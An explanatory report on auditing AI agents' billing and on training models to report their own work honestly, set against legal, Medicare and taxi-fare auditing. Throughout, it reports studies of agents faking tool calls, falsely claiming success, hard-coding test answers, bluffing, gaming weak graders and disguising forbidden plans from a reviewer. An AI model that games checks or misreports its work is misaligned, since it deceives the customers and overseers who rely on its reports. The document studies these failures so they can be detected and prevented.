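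Several fields would be especially useful to an auditor, and most have a counterpart on a detailed legal bill.

| Field in an agent's log | Counterpart on a legal bill | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Run and parent agent | Client and case | Subagents' tokens look unexplained |
| Model that answered | Who did the work | A cheaper model's work appears at a higher rate |
| Each kind of token, per request | Time per task | The auditor cannot apply the right rates |
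| Time of each request | Date of the entry | The auditor cannot tell whether a cache had expired |
| Reason for a retry | Explanation of repeated work | The customer may pay for the vendor's outage |

Knowing who did the work matters because law partners sometimes bill a junior colleague's work as their own, a practice called "ghost billing". An agent vendor could do the same by running easy steps on a cheap model and charging for an expensive one. The LEDES Oversight Committee's *LOC Revised Timekeeper Classification Codes* give legal bills a standard way to identify the type of worker. For agents, a model name in the log is useful evidence only if someone other than the vendor can confirm it.

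Even researchers with access to their own logs can have trouble reconstructing costs. *NatureBench* (2026) tested coding agents on 90 scientific problems and reported average token use and cost for ten agents. Five of these ran other companies' models through Claude Code, and their logged output counts were incomplete. The researchers instead estimated output from the text these agents had written, at four characters per token. This estimate would miss any reasoning that the logs omitted.

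Some charges in *NatureBench* could not be estimated, including certain cache-storage fees, because the logs did not contain enough information. OpenAI also charges more for requests with very long contexts, but the Codex logs gave only totals for each run. GPT-5.5 used an average of 8.25 million input tokens, which could mean 100 requests of 82,500 tokens or 20 requests of 412,500. If the higher rate began at 300,000 tokens, it would apply to every request in the second case and none in the first, so a customer with only the run's total could not check the bill.

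### Surprise checks and separate recorders

The Defense Contract Audit Agency also carries out floor checks, in which auditors visit employees' workplaces unannounced and check that they are doing the jobs they charge their time to. This can reveal workers who are absent or who are working on one contract while billing another.

A customer could have an auditor replay randomly chosen steps of an agent's work. The auditor restores the files as they were at that point, repeats the recorded tool call and compares the result with the transcript. If the transcript records 80 passing tests but three fail in the replay, the auditor should find out whether the record is false or the conditions have changed.

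A small number of replays can reveal a common problem. If 5% of runs contain a false test result, and a replay always exposes it, the chance that replaying *n* randomly chosen runs finds none is 0.95ⁿ. This falls below 5% at 59 runs. If only 1% of runs contain a false result, the auditor needs to replay 299.

Replays are less useful for checking the amount of work. Because token use varies so much between runs, a replay that uses fewer tokens doesn't prove that the original run was padded. Some actions, such as sending a payment, are unsafe to repeat, and web pages may have changed. The auditor would therefore need a copy of the original environment, including any outside services.

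Floor checks also work partly by deterrence, because an employee who knows that an auditor may appear has a reason to keep honest records. An agent may start each run with no memory of the last and no information about earlier audits. Random replays would therefore have to influence the vendor, which can change the agent's instructions or training after a bad result.

Contractors also have to separate duties. The agency advises them to keep timekeeping separate from payroll and to prevent supervisors who are responsible for a contract's budget from entering their employees' hours. Otherwise, a supervisor whose project was over budget could move hours to another contract.

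A separate program should record what an agent does, in a log the agent cannot edit. An agent with broad permission to run commands on the user's computer may be able to change the session files that Claude Code keeps there. METR found faked tool calls in OpenAI agents' transcripts, which is a reason to take this risk seriously. The harness could instead send each event immediately to storage under a different account, where the harness can add entries but not change or delete them.

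Stripe recommends this kind of append-only storage. If someone finds an error, the system adds a correction that refers to the original event, so anyone can later replay the events and see how they led to the bill. Law firms have a comparable problem when a partner edits a draft bill before the client sees it. The State Bar of California advises arbitrators to examine upward changes closely and make the lawyer justify them. An auditor of agents could start with corrections that increased the charge.

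Protecting the log from the agent doesn't protect it from the vendor. A customer who runs the harness can route its traffic through a separate program that records every request and response, including those of subagents. This gives the customer an independent list of calls, but not the hidden reasoning. If the vendor runs the agent on its own servers, the customer would need an outside auditor with access to the vendor's systems.

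### From a sample to the whole bill

A company may have hundreds of thousands of agent runs on one bill, too many to check by hand. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, has the same problem with medical claims. Its auditors can take a random sample, compare the claims with patients' records and project the overpayment onto all the claims from the same period. By law, Medicare's contractors may project an overpayment this way only if they find a sustained or high level of error, or if earlier efforts to educate the doctor or hospital have failed.

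Suppose a customer with a $1 million bill draws 400 agent runs at random and finds that 6% of their charges were for work the agents did not do. This suggests an overcharge of $60,000 on the whole bill. Another sample would have given a different figure, and the standard error measures how much such figures typically vary. In this example it is 1.5 percentage points, which implies a standard deviation of about 30 points between runs (1.5 × √400). That is plausible if most runs are billed correctly and a few are badly wrong.

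The lower limit of a two-sided 90% confidence interval is 1.645 standard errors below the estimate. Here that is 6 − 1.645 × 1.5, or about 3.5%, so the customer would claim about $35,000. The claim would exceed the true overcharge in about 5% of such audits. Medicare's contractors generally use a one-sided 90% limit, which is 1.28 standard errors below the estimate. Using that limit would raise the claim to about $41,000, with about a 10% chance of claiming too much.

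Projection makes a large difference because individual runs are cheap. If the 400 runs cost $1.21 each, as in the cached forty-step example, the overcharge in the sample is only $29. A vendor that refunded only proven errors would have little reason to fix its meter. To claim the $35,000, the customer would probably need a contract that allows audits and specifies how to project the results.

Using the lower limit favors the vendor, but the customer can reduce this advantage by checking more runs. With 1,600 runs, the standard error would fall to 0.75 points and the lower limit would rise to about 4.8%, or $48,000. But the 1,200 extra checks would add only about $12,300 to the claim, so they would be worth doing only if each cost less than about $10. This kind of audit therefore makes most sense when software does most of the checking.

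The method can go wrong in three ways:

- **The sample isn't random.** If the customer picks runs that looked suspicious, the error rate in the sample will probably be higher than in the whole bill. If the vendor picks them, it may be lower. The customer needs a complete list of billed runs and should draw the sample from it.
- **A few runs contain most of the overcharge.** If one run in 1,000 has a huge error, a sample of 400 will contain none of these runs 67% of the time. Auditors can reduce this risk by checking all the most expensive runs and sampling the rest.
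- **The checker makes mistakes.** Suppose the real overcharge in the sample is 4%, but the checker wrongly adds 2 points. With the same standard error, the correct lower limit would be about 1.5%, or $15,000, less than half of the amount claimed. A larger sample would not fix this, because the interval covers only the luck of the draw.

Checker errors are a bigger problem when looking for padding than when looking for false charges. An auditor can usually establish whether a recorded test took place, but people may reasonably disagree about whether a second test was needed. Medical auditors also have to judge necessity, but they have coverage rules and patients' records to guide them. Customers of AI agents have no comparable standard for how many times an agent should reread a file. Extrapolating a language model's estimate of waste to a $1 million bill would probably start a dispute.

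### What restrains sellers in practice

Field experiments suggest that sellers adjust their cheating to what customers know and who is paying. In *What Drives Taxi Drivers?*, Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2013) sent undercover passengers on 348 taxi rides in Athens. The passengers posed as locals, Greeks from out of town or foreigners. Drivers took longer detours with passengers who seemed unfamiliar with the city. They manipulated the fare mainly for foreigners, who seemed not to know how local fares worked.

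Detours are padding and manipulated fares are overcharging, so the two kinds of knowledge protected passengers against different things. For agents, published token prices and clear usage records help customers catch false charges. To catch padding, customers also need to know roughly how much work the job should take, for example from records of similar runs.

Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2016), in *Insurance Coverage of Customers Induces Dishonesty of Sellers in Markets for Credence Goods*, tested how repair bills change when someone else pays. They took computers with a prepared fault to repair shops in Austria and told some of the shops that insurance would cover the repair. The average bill was about €70 without insurance and more than 80% higher with it. The increase came mainly from replacing more parts than necessary and charging for more working time, so it included both padding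 and overcharging.

The effect also appears when an employer pays. In a later study of about 400 taxi rides in Athens, Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2017) had some passengers say their employer would reimburse them. These passengers were about 17% more likely to pay more than the correct fare.

Many developers who use agents are in a similar position, because they see the work while their employer gets the bill. The comparison is imperfect because a driver or repairer can assess each customer, whereas an AI provider normally applies the same meter and prices to everyone. But a vendor could choose more expensive default settings for business accounts, where the user is less likely to object to the cost. None of the experiments tested audits, so they cannot show how much auditing would reduce overcharging. They suggest that companies should show the cost of each run to the developer who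 requested it, since that person is best placed to recognise unnecessary work.

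## How can models be trained to account honestly for their work?

Audits catch false work reports after the agent has written them, whereas training could make the reports more accurate from the start. But the model should not supply everything in them. Token counts, running times and tool calls are already recorded, and the harness can copy them into the report after the model finishes writing. Training a model to recall its token use would at best teach it to reproduce a number that a program can look up.

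Other statements in a work report have no meter behind them.

| Statement in a work report | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|
| The run used 1.9 million input tokens | The usage record |
| The agent ran the tests twice | The transcript |
| The agent only skimmed 60 of the 240 proofs | Partly the transcript, which shows what the agent opened but not how carefully it checked |
| The second test run was necessary | Other runs of the same task that left it out |
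| The repair probably works for older accounts too | Later tests, if anyone runs them |

A script can supply the token count and the number of test runs. The other statements in a model's account of its work depend on the model's judgement, so training matters for those. Most of the relevant research is about honesty in general, such as admitting a shortcut, and very little of it covers training models to report the tokens, time or money they used.

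### How training pays for false reports

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader reads the model's final message but not the transcript, the claim "I checked all 240 proofs" earns the same reward whether or not it is true. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) acknowledges that models may learn to trick fallible graders, because successful tricks are highly rewarded.

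Many graders are language models, and they are easily misled by superficial features of a run. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested five of them on runs in which agents had falsely claimed success. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of false successes from other runs, no grader scored above 0.65 on customer-service tasks, even with the full task description. The graders relied on confident closing language in these tasks and on the amount of activity in a second set, so training agents against these graders could reward padding as well as false claims. Simple detectors based on word frequencies scored 0.83 and 0.95 on the two sets.

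Showing the grader the transcript solves only part of the problem. Smyth and colleagues point out that a grader can inspect a whole run and still give it a single score. If an agent fixes a fault and then reports a test it never ran, a high score reinforces both the fix and the false report.

Some claims cannot be checked even with complete records. For example, passing tests cannot prove that a program has no bugs, although a failing test can prove that it has one. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out when rewarding such claims teaches a model to bluff. Suppose the model reviews a faulty program. If it answers "correct", it earns a certain reward *b*, because the grader has no proof to the contrary. If it answers "buggy" and gives an input meant to make the program fail, it earns *r* only if the input works, which happens with probability *p*. The honest answer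 therefore earns more on average when *pr* > *b*. Before this training, one small coding model found a working input in 73.5% of its attempts, so with *r* set at 1, any *b* above 0.735 would favour the bluff.

The researchers tested the rule on logic puzzles, code review and school mathematics, where "I don't know" was the unchecked answer. No run with *pr/b* above 1 ended with the model mostly bluffing, but most runs below 1 did, although some models recovered because they got better at the honest task quickly enough. Runs just above 1 often became less honest before they improved, since the model also learned to answer "correct" from the correct programs in the training set. In one of the puzzle experiments, the researchers could still read the right answer from the model's internal activity after its honesty had collapsed, so the model had not simply lost the ability to tell.

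Rewarding the honest answer too generously caused a different problem. With *pr/b* at 3, two coding models called about half of the correct programs buggy. A company that rewards agents too generously for admitting faults may therefore get reports of faults that do not exist. Starting with a generous reward and reducing it once the model had improved worked better in these experiments. A puzzle model trained this way stayed at least 67% honest in three runs at a reward ratio just below the threshold, while the same model trained at that ratio from the start was at most 47% honest after 160 steps.

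### Separate rewards for admissions

When training GPT-5, OpenAI included tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded the model for saying so. According to the system card, the share of deceptive answers was lower than for o3, an earlier model. It fell from 47% to 17% on coding tasks, from 61% to 11% when web-browsing tools were broken, and from 87% to 9% on questions about images that OpenAI had removed. The two models differ in other ways, so the new training may not explain the whole improvement. OpenAI's later models still gave misleading accounts of most of the reviews they left incomplete in OverclaimBench, where the work was long but possible.

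OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that does not depend on impossible tasks. It trained a version of GPT-5 to add a second statement, the confession, after its main answer:

1. The model answers the user, and a grader scores the answer in the usual way.
2. A further message asks for a confession. The model lists the instructions it should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and names anything it was unsure about.
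3. A separate grader scores the confession for honesty alone.
4. The confession's score has no effect on the score for the main answer.

A model that cheated on a test can therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the model would be unlikely to cheat the confession's grader too. On a hard programming task, an honest attempt might pass 10% of the time and a trick 50% of the time, so the trick earns more reward on average. In the confession, a false denial might also work 50% of the time. But the model can easily show how it did the trick, and if the grader accepts that admission more than half the time, honesty earns more reward on average.

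An experiment with a weak grader supports this. The model had to write sentences of exactly 12 or 18 words, and the grader was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, and the grader increasingly accepted them. The same grader scored the model's confessions, but they still became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all its failures.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction without confessing it in an average of 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all answers rather than of violations. If the model had broken instructions in 40% of its answers, for example, it would have left 11% of the violations unconfessed. Most of the missed cases involved ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model had not recognised. In follow-up tests, Barak and colleagues found that training made the model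 more likely to admit that its bad behaviour had broken an instruction. However, results seemed to get worse on a test of deliberate underperformance, where the model often admitted giving wrong answers without admitting why.

Confessions are promising for work reports because the grader does not need to know the truth in advance, so a company could use them throughout agent training. But the method does not change the main answer, so the customer would still receive the false claim about 240 proofs and would learn the truth only if the vendor also showed the confession. An agent that repeats a subagent's false claim may not know it has anything to confess. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may answer honestly only the questions it is asked, so a vendor that wants admissions of unnecessary work would have to ask about it.

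Models sometimes account honestly for their work when simply asked to. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested three recent Claude models on programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating, for example by hard-coding the answer to a faulty test. When asked for a final report to the user, the agents disclosed the shortcut in all 55 runs in which they had cheated. Before that request, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 had mentioned it in none of their 52 cheating runs, mostly because they had written no visible text. Agents disclosed much less in OverclaimBench, even though its prompts also asked them to describe their work, possibly because hard-coding an answer is a single, deliberate step, while an unread file leaves no trace in the agent's context.

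Training on admissions can also carry over from simple cases to harder ones. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) used 770 short examples in which a model answered a school-level question and then said truthfully whether its answer was right. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), models trained this way became more willing to reveal hidden objectives. *Split Personality Training* instead trains an add-on to report honestly. The add-on stays switched off while the main model works, so training it cannot make the main model worse at its job.

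Admissions may also be false. *Did you lie?* (2026) found that Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, confessed on 17.5% to 20% of questions about four habits it had not been trained to have. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. A vendor that deducted the charge for every confessed mistake would need to check the confessions too.

### Rewards checked against the record

A training reward can depend on whether the agent's report matches what it did, as long as the agent cannot alter the evidence. In *Signed RL Environments*, Ghosh (2026) built tasks in which a separate program signs each command as the agent runs it. After the run, a checker calculates the reward from the signed record and the final files, ignoring the agent's account of its steps.

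In one task, the agent has to write a small library and report whether its last test run passed. One of the 17 tests fails for every correct solution, so the truthful answer is "failed". The agent scores 1 only if the code works, the test files are unchanged, and the report matches the last test run. If it writes correct code but reports a test run that never happened, it scores 0.

Before releasing a task, Ghosh checks that honest solutions score 1 and scripted cheats score 0. The library task has 22 such cheats, including a fake test program that prints a passing result. Claude Opus 5.5 passed all 16 of its attempts without cheating. But no one has yet trained a model on these tasks, and a model trained against the checker might find holes that don't show up in ordinary runs. Ghosh's company sells licenses to similar tasks.

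The all-or-nothing score gives a model no reward for reporting honestly when it fails the task. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, failed an earlier version of the task three times and reported honestly each time, but it scored 0, the same as if it had lied. A company could fix this by weighting the parts of the score separately, which the released tasks allow.

Yang and colleagues similarly propose keeping the work fixed and comparing an overstated report, an accurate one and an excessively cautious one. All three would get the same credit for the task but different scores for reporting. The cautious report matters because an agent penalized only for false claims can avoid the penalty by saying very little.

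Suppose an agent has read 180 of 240 proofs. The grader gives one point for each proof whose status the agent reports correctly and deducts three for each one it reports incorrectly.

| Report | Correct | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I read all 240 proofs" | 180 | 60 | 0 |
| "I read these 180 and not the other 60" | 240 | 0 | 240 |
| "I may have missed some proofs" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For claims that are harder to count, a company could use a detector such as FaithDetector. It missed 13% of the false claims in Yang and colleagues' test, and training would tend to reward the claims it missed. Yang and colleagues warn that agents may learn to evade an imperfect detector, and they have not tested theirs in training.

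Reported numbers need a different check. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) checks whether each answer came from the output of a command, material the agent was given, text the agent typed by hand, or no source. This would expose an invented figure but might miss a real figure from the wrong experiment, which was the more common fault in the AI-written papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined.

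### Automated research on honesty

Agents can also search for better training methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten problems, including deception, unsupported claims and hidden uncertainty. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried each one on a small open model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the results and rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

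The best methods improved on the untrained model for all ten problems, including on a test the agents had never seen, and they worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They beat the best ideas from 28 experienced human researchers on all seven problems the humans tackled. The comparison favours the agents, since each agent result was the best of about 150 attempts and the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results. In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 created about 2,400 training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which raised that model's alignment score to 65%. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

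These results concern honesty in general. The deception tests measured whether a model under pressure would say something it knew to be false, while agents in OverclaimBench overclaimed without any pressure in the prompt. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. This gap is serious for work reports because such training may be what teaches agents to overclaim.

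The project's own agents sometimes made false reports. Each agent described its method in writing before training began. Another model compared the description with the code and rejected it if the two differed materially. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In eight of these, the agent tried to mislead the reviewer, for instance by disguising a forbidden plan.

### Scoring estimates

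Training a model to give honest estimates requires a different kind of reward, because even a perfect forecaster cannot know exactly how a run will go. Suppose an agent thinks a task has a 40% chance of using 100,000 tokens, a 40% chance of using 200,000 and a 20% chance of using 800,000. The best single number for it to report depends on how training scores the estimate.

The table compares three scoring rules, and lower is better for each. Absolute error is the distance between the estimate and the actual figure. Squared error squares that distance, so large misses count for much more. The 90th-percentile score adds a penalty of 0.9 for each token the estimate falls below the actual figure and 0.1 for each token above it.

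| Estimate reported | Average absolute error | Average squared error | Average 90th-percentile score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 180,000 | 102 billion | 162,000 |
| 200,000 | **160,000** | 76 billion | 112,000 |
| 280,000 | 208,000 | **69.6 billion** | 104,000 |
| 800,000 | 520,000 | 340 billion | **52,000** |

Under absolute error, the best-scoring estimate is the median, 200,000, which is a reasonable estimate for a typical run. Under squared error, it is the mean, 280,000. No single run would use that amount, but a customer planning 1,000 such tasks needs the mean because the expected total is 280 million tokens. Under the 90th-percentile score, the best estimate is 800,000, the lowest of the three possible amounts that would cover at least 90% of runs. A customer needs that number to set a limit for one run.

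All three are honest answers, so a prompt that asks only for "an estimate" can be misunderstood. If the agent gives the median and the customer multiplies it by 1,000, the budget will be 80 million tokens too small. This ambiguity doesn't excuse the coding agents' low forecasts described earlier, because those were too low for most repairs, and a correct median is too low at most half the time.

An agent can also give a range. One standard score for a 90% range, where lower is better, adds the range's width to 20 times the distance by which the actual figure falls outside it. In the example, a range of 100,000 to 200,000 tokens scores 100,000 for its width plus an average of 2.4 million for misses. A range of 100,000 to 800,000 scores only 700,000, so the agent does better by admitting how uncertain it is.

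The same approach works for judgements that no meter records. Suppose an agent believes its repair has a 70% chance of working in every case. The Brier score, a common scoring rule, sets the penalty as the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Stating 70% gives an average penalty of 0.21, while claiming certainty gives 0.30. The agent therefore gains nothing on average by sounding surer than it is, though the trainer still has to find out whether the repair worked.

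Agents can also game rewards for accurate forecasts. If training rewards an agent for using exactly as many tokens as it predicted, the agent can forecast 800,000 and then rerun tests until it has used that many. Trainers can avoid this by comparing the forecast with token use in separate runs of the same task. They should take the actual token count from the meter, because an agent that reports its own usage could adjust the figure to match its forecast.

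Few studies have trained models on resource estimates. Lin and colleagues did so in *BAGEN*, with the mixed results described earlier.

### Training for cheaper runs

Some researchers include usage in the training reward, because an honest account of wasted work doesn't reduce its cost. *ToolSearcher* (2026) compares the number of tool calls an agent makes with the number in an expert's solution. The agent gets the full efficiency reward if it makes no more calls than the expert, and the reward falls steadily to zero at twice that number. If the expert made four calls, an agent that makes six gets half the efficiency reward and one that makes eight gets none. An agent that makes only one call also gets the full efficiency reward, so only the separate score for the answer discourages it from skipping steps.

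*ToolSciVer* (2026) compares several attempts at the same task and favours correct ones that use close to the fewest tool calls. This avoids rewarding quick wrong answers. But the shortest correct attempt may have skipped a check that happened not to matter that time, and training would make skipping it more common.

Deducting points for every step can discourage an agent from making useful checks. *OpenSec* (2026), a test environment for agents that respond to computer attacks, awards 1 point for a correct protective action and deducts 0.1 for every step. The agent earns that point only by carrying out the action, not by reporting it, though a separate part of the score rewards correctly identifying details of the attack. If a check takes five steps and has a 40% chance of leading to one more correct action, the agent loses 0.5 points by making it and gains 0.4 on average. An agent trained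 only to maximise this score would learn to skip the check, even if a customer would gladly pay for it.

Rewarding agents directly for checking their work can lead them to pad it with unnecessary steps. In *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), one part of the reward is for covering all the required steps. Taken alone, that part encourages extra tool calls, because each call is another chance to match a required step. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes an agent that could satisfy a requirement for repeated repair attempts by running the same test several times. The remedy was a set of automatic checks that deduct points for repeated or empty commands and never award any.

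*Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2026) gives agents that edit records in office software small bonuses for looking up a record before changing it and for confirming the change afterwards, and deducts points for exceeding a set number of calls. Someone has to decide which checks earn a bonus, and *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) shows how much that choice matters. One of its reward schemes rewards a coding agent for testing between edits, while another penalises tests and rewards submitting the edits immediately.

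*Doing More with Less Tokens* (2026) trains coding agents to avoid unproductive turns while solving as many problems as before, and describes itself as one of the first attempts to do both. Earlier methods mostly shortened a model's reasoning or penalised total tokens on simpler tasks such as web search.

Savings are better measured for methods that leave the model unchanged. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* reports that letting a robot agent write short programs cut its token use by a factor of 4.48 on one set of tasks that it could solve either way. Model calls fell by a factor of 2.55, and tokens read per call fell by a factor of 1.76. Hrubec (2026), in *Reducing Token Usage of State-in-Context Agents using Minification*, shortened the source code that a coding agent reads, for example by removing inessential text. This cut input tokens by 42%, but the share of problems solved also fell by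 12 percentage points. Any method that cuts tokens therefore also needs to be tested for its effect on performance.

A penalty on usage could also teach an agent to understate its use. If the trainer takes the token count from the agent's report, the easiest way for the agent to lower the penalty is to report fewer tokens. Taking the count from the meter removes that incentive, but the meter has to include subagents, or the agent can lower its measured use by handing work to them.

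Skipped checks are harder to prevent. A trainer could apply the usage penalty only to runs that pass an independent test, and exclude the checks a customer requires from the usage count. The trainer could also score the report separately on whether it discloses any of these checks that the agent skipped. These risks follow from the reward formulas, but their size is unknown. To measure it, researchers could train the same agent with and without a usage penalty, then count the skipped checks in the transcripts and see how many the agent disclosed in its work reports.

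## Would paying for results remove the problem?

Unlike a training penalty on usage, which acts on the model, payment by result acts on the company that sells it. If the customer pays a set price when a job succeeds and nothing when it fails, an unnecessary step costs the vendor money without bringing in revenue. The vendor then has no reason to pad usage, and the customer no longer needs to check the token count. But the vendor can earn more by counting more jobs as successes, and it has to recover the cost of runs that fail or take longer than expected.

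### Four ways to charge

| Payment | Who pays when a run takes longer than expected | How the seller can gain at the customer's expense |
|---|---|---|
| By usage | Customer | Pad the work or inflate the count |
| Flat subscription | Seller, up to the plan's usage limit | Put less effort into each job |
| Fixed price per task | Seller | Do the least the customer will accept |
| By result | Seller, who also pays for failed runs | Stretch the definition of success or report it falsely |

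In *Teaming Up with AI*, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) warn that paying by the token can make agents wordy and that subscriptions can lead sellers to settle for lower quality.

Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* lists versions of all four schemes: credits for each action, $125 per employee per month for unmetered use, $2 per conversation, or $2 per resolved query. Each action costs 20 credits, or 10 cents, and in one of Salesforce's examples an agent takes two actions to tell someone where an order is. Salesforce says its agents have resolved 70% of inquiries on its own help site. At that rate, payment by result would average $1.40 per inquiry, seven times the cost of two actions. It would be cheaper only if inquiries averaged more than 14 actions, though the $2 also covers data charges that Salesforce otherwise meters.

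Paying for results does not have to cost more. In April, HubSpot switched its customer-service agent from $1.00 per conversation to $0.50 per resolved conversation. At its reported 65% resolution rate, the old price came to about $1.54 per resolved conversation, so HubSpot took on the cost of failures and cut the price by about two-thirds.

### What counts as a resolved query?

Many of the published prices for results are in customer service, where the buyer is the business that pays for the agent and the user is the person who asks it for help. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing*, cite a survey in which 23% of companies building AI products charged by outcome, up from 18% six months earlier. OpenAI has also begun to offer outcome-based pricing to some major customers, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers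 Pay Only When the AI Works*.

The table compares five vendors. The terms for Fin (an agent formerly sold by Intercom), Zendesk, HubSpot and Atlassian come from the companies' own documentation, including HubSpot's *Understand the customer agent* and Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions*. Atlassian's price comes from a forum exchange between Sanders and de Vera (2026), which quotes its pricing page. Salesforce's rules come from *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*, in which Prasad Raje, a Salesforce executive, explained them to Martin.

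| Vendor | Price | When the vendor charges |
|---|---|---|
| Fin | $0.99 | The user confirms the answer helped, or does not ask for more help within 24 hours |
| HubSpot | $0.50 | The agent shares a source or performs an action, and the user does not ask for a person within 72 hours |
| Salesforce | $2.00 | After at least two turns, the session ends with no request for a person and no negative final feedback |
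| Atlassian | $1.00 | The agent does not hand over to a person, and Atlassian's language model judges the query resolved |
| Zendesk | Not published | The user does not follow up for 72 hours, and Zendesk's language model judges the query resolved |

Under some of these rules, a buyer can pay for a query that the agent did not resolve. According to Fin's documentation, a frustrated user who leaves after an answer counts as a resolution unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the user to a person. Salesforce announced that it would not charge if a user "walks away unhappy". But Raje told Martin that Salesforce cannot see why someone closes a tab, so it charges for users who leave without complaining. If one in five of Fin's billed resolutions were false, the buyer would pay $1.24 for each real one.

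The way a vendor defines a result can also reward particular behaviour. Fin charges when a user falls silent after an answer but not after a clarifying question, so it can earn more by answering a vague query at once than by asking what the user meant. HubSpot can charge even if one of the buyer's staff takes over, as long as the user didn't ask for a person. According to *Get the #1 AI Agent*, Fin charges $9.99 when its agent finds that a sales prospect meets the buyer's criteria and $0.99 when it rejects one. These documents contain no evidence that any vendor has exploited its rules, but each vendor controls the agent whose conduct determines the charge.

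Customers have already disputed what counts as a result. In a 2024 comment on Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!*, a customer complained that the company had counted about 1,300 resolutions in 30 days, many of them false. The customer's plan covered 210 a month, and the expected extra cost was over $10,000 a year for a bot that had not changed.

Zendesk's current rules, introduced in May 2026, are stricter, because silence alone no longer triggers a charge. But Zendesk runs the model that decides whether a query was resolved. Díaz (2026), in *Zendesk AI Review 2026*, found no published accuracy rate, outside audit or process for disputing a decision. Díaz's company sells a competing product, but the lack of an independent check still matters. In Advani's tests, confident closing language misled language-model graders, so an agent tuned to maximise verified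 resolutions could learn to sound confident.

Paying for results replaces a count of tokens, which the vendor controls, with a count of successes, which the vendor usually controls too. Successes are easier to check because the buyer can read the conversations, ask users whether their problems were solved, and audit a random sample of the charges. Some terms also give buyers partial protection. Fin removes the charge if the user returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period, whereas HubSpot fixes the result after 72 hours and ignores later complaints.

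### The price of a thorough run

Even with a perfect measure of success, paying for results can be expensive. Suppose a cheap run costs the seller $1 and succeeds 60% of the time, while a thorough run costs $3 and succeeds 90% of the time. The buyer cannot see which run the seller chose, and pays *P* for a success and nothing for a failure.

The seller earns 0.6*P* − 1 on average from the cheap run and 0.9*P* − 3 from the thorough one. It will choose the thorough run only if the additional revenue, 0.3*P*, covers the additional $2 cost, so *P* must be at least $6.67. The buyer then pays $6 on average for work that costs the seller $3. To get the cheap run, the buyer would need to offer only $1.67 per success, or $1 on average.

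If a success is worth *V* to the buyer, the thorough run leaves the buyer with 0.9*V* − 6 and the cheap one with 0.6*V* − 1, so the buyer prefers the thorough run only when *V* is at least $16.67. But if we count the seller's costs instead of the payments, the thorough run creates more value than the cheap one once *V* exceeds $6.67. The table uses a *V* of $12, which is between those two values.

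| | Cheap run | Thorough run |
|---|---|---|
| Payment per success | $1.67 | $6.67 |
| Buyer's average gain | $6.20 | $4.80 |
| Seller's average profit | $0.00 | $3.00 |
| Total | $6.20 | $7.80 |

The buyer chooses the cheap run, which loses $1.60 of possible value. Competition does not solve this, because a seller that cuts its price below $6.67 will earn more from the cheap run.

Payment by usage could be cheaper here. At a 20% markup on cost, the buyer would pay $3.60 for the thorough run. The seller would have to pad the run by two-thirds before the bill reached the $6 the buyer pays on average under payment by result.

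The example also assumes a single attempt. If the buyer can detect failures immediately and each new attempt has the same chance of success, repeating the cheap run costs $1.67 per success, compared with $3.33 for the thorough one. The seller would then be right to start with the cheap run. The problem arises when failures appear late, as when a software patch breaks after several weeks.

### Contracts that account for hidden effort

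Sreenivas and Larson apply payment by result to the seller described earlier, who secretly chooses a model and a token budget. The buyer pays the seller a fixed share of the result's value and can check the result's accuracy for free.

When the seller has only one model, it does no work unless its share of the result's value exceeds a threshold, *τ*, which is higher when tokens are expensive or accuracy rises slowly. The buyer's best offer is a share equal to the square root of *τ*. If *τ* is 0.04, the buyer offers 20%, and the seller reaches 80% of the model's maximum accuracy. If the seller received the full value, it would reach 96%. Under these assumptions, the buyer's best contract always leads the seller to use half as many tokens as would be best for both together, so paying for results stops the padding but leads the seller to do too little work.

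A seller with two models usually switches to the stronger one only above a certain share. Sreenivas and Larson fitted their mathematical model to six small open language models answering mathematics and general-knowledge questions, then had simple learning programs play the buyer and seller. For two Llama models on mathematics, the theory predicted a switch at a share of 37%, and the program playing the seller learned to switch at 41%. In another pair, the seller never chose the stronger model at any share, even though that model could reach 75% accuracy and the weaker one only 50%. The stronger model needed about 980 tokens before it began to produce correct answers. Sreenivas and Larson mostly chose token costs that would produce a switch, so their results are better evidence for the theory than for how vendors will behave.

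Checking quality usually costs money. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies a buyer who first sees a rough measure of quality, then uses a rule agreed in advance to decide whether to pay for a closer inspection. The provider knows the rule and secretly picks the most profitable model. The paper assumes that payments to the provider cannot be negative and that more expensive models are more likely to get good evaluations.

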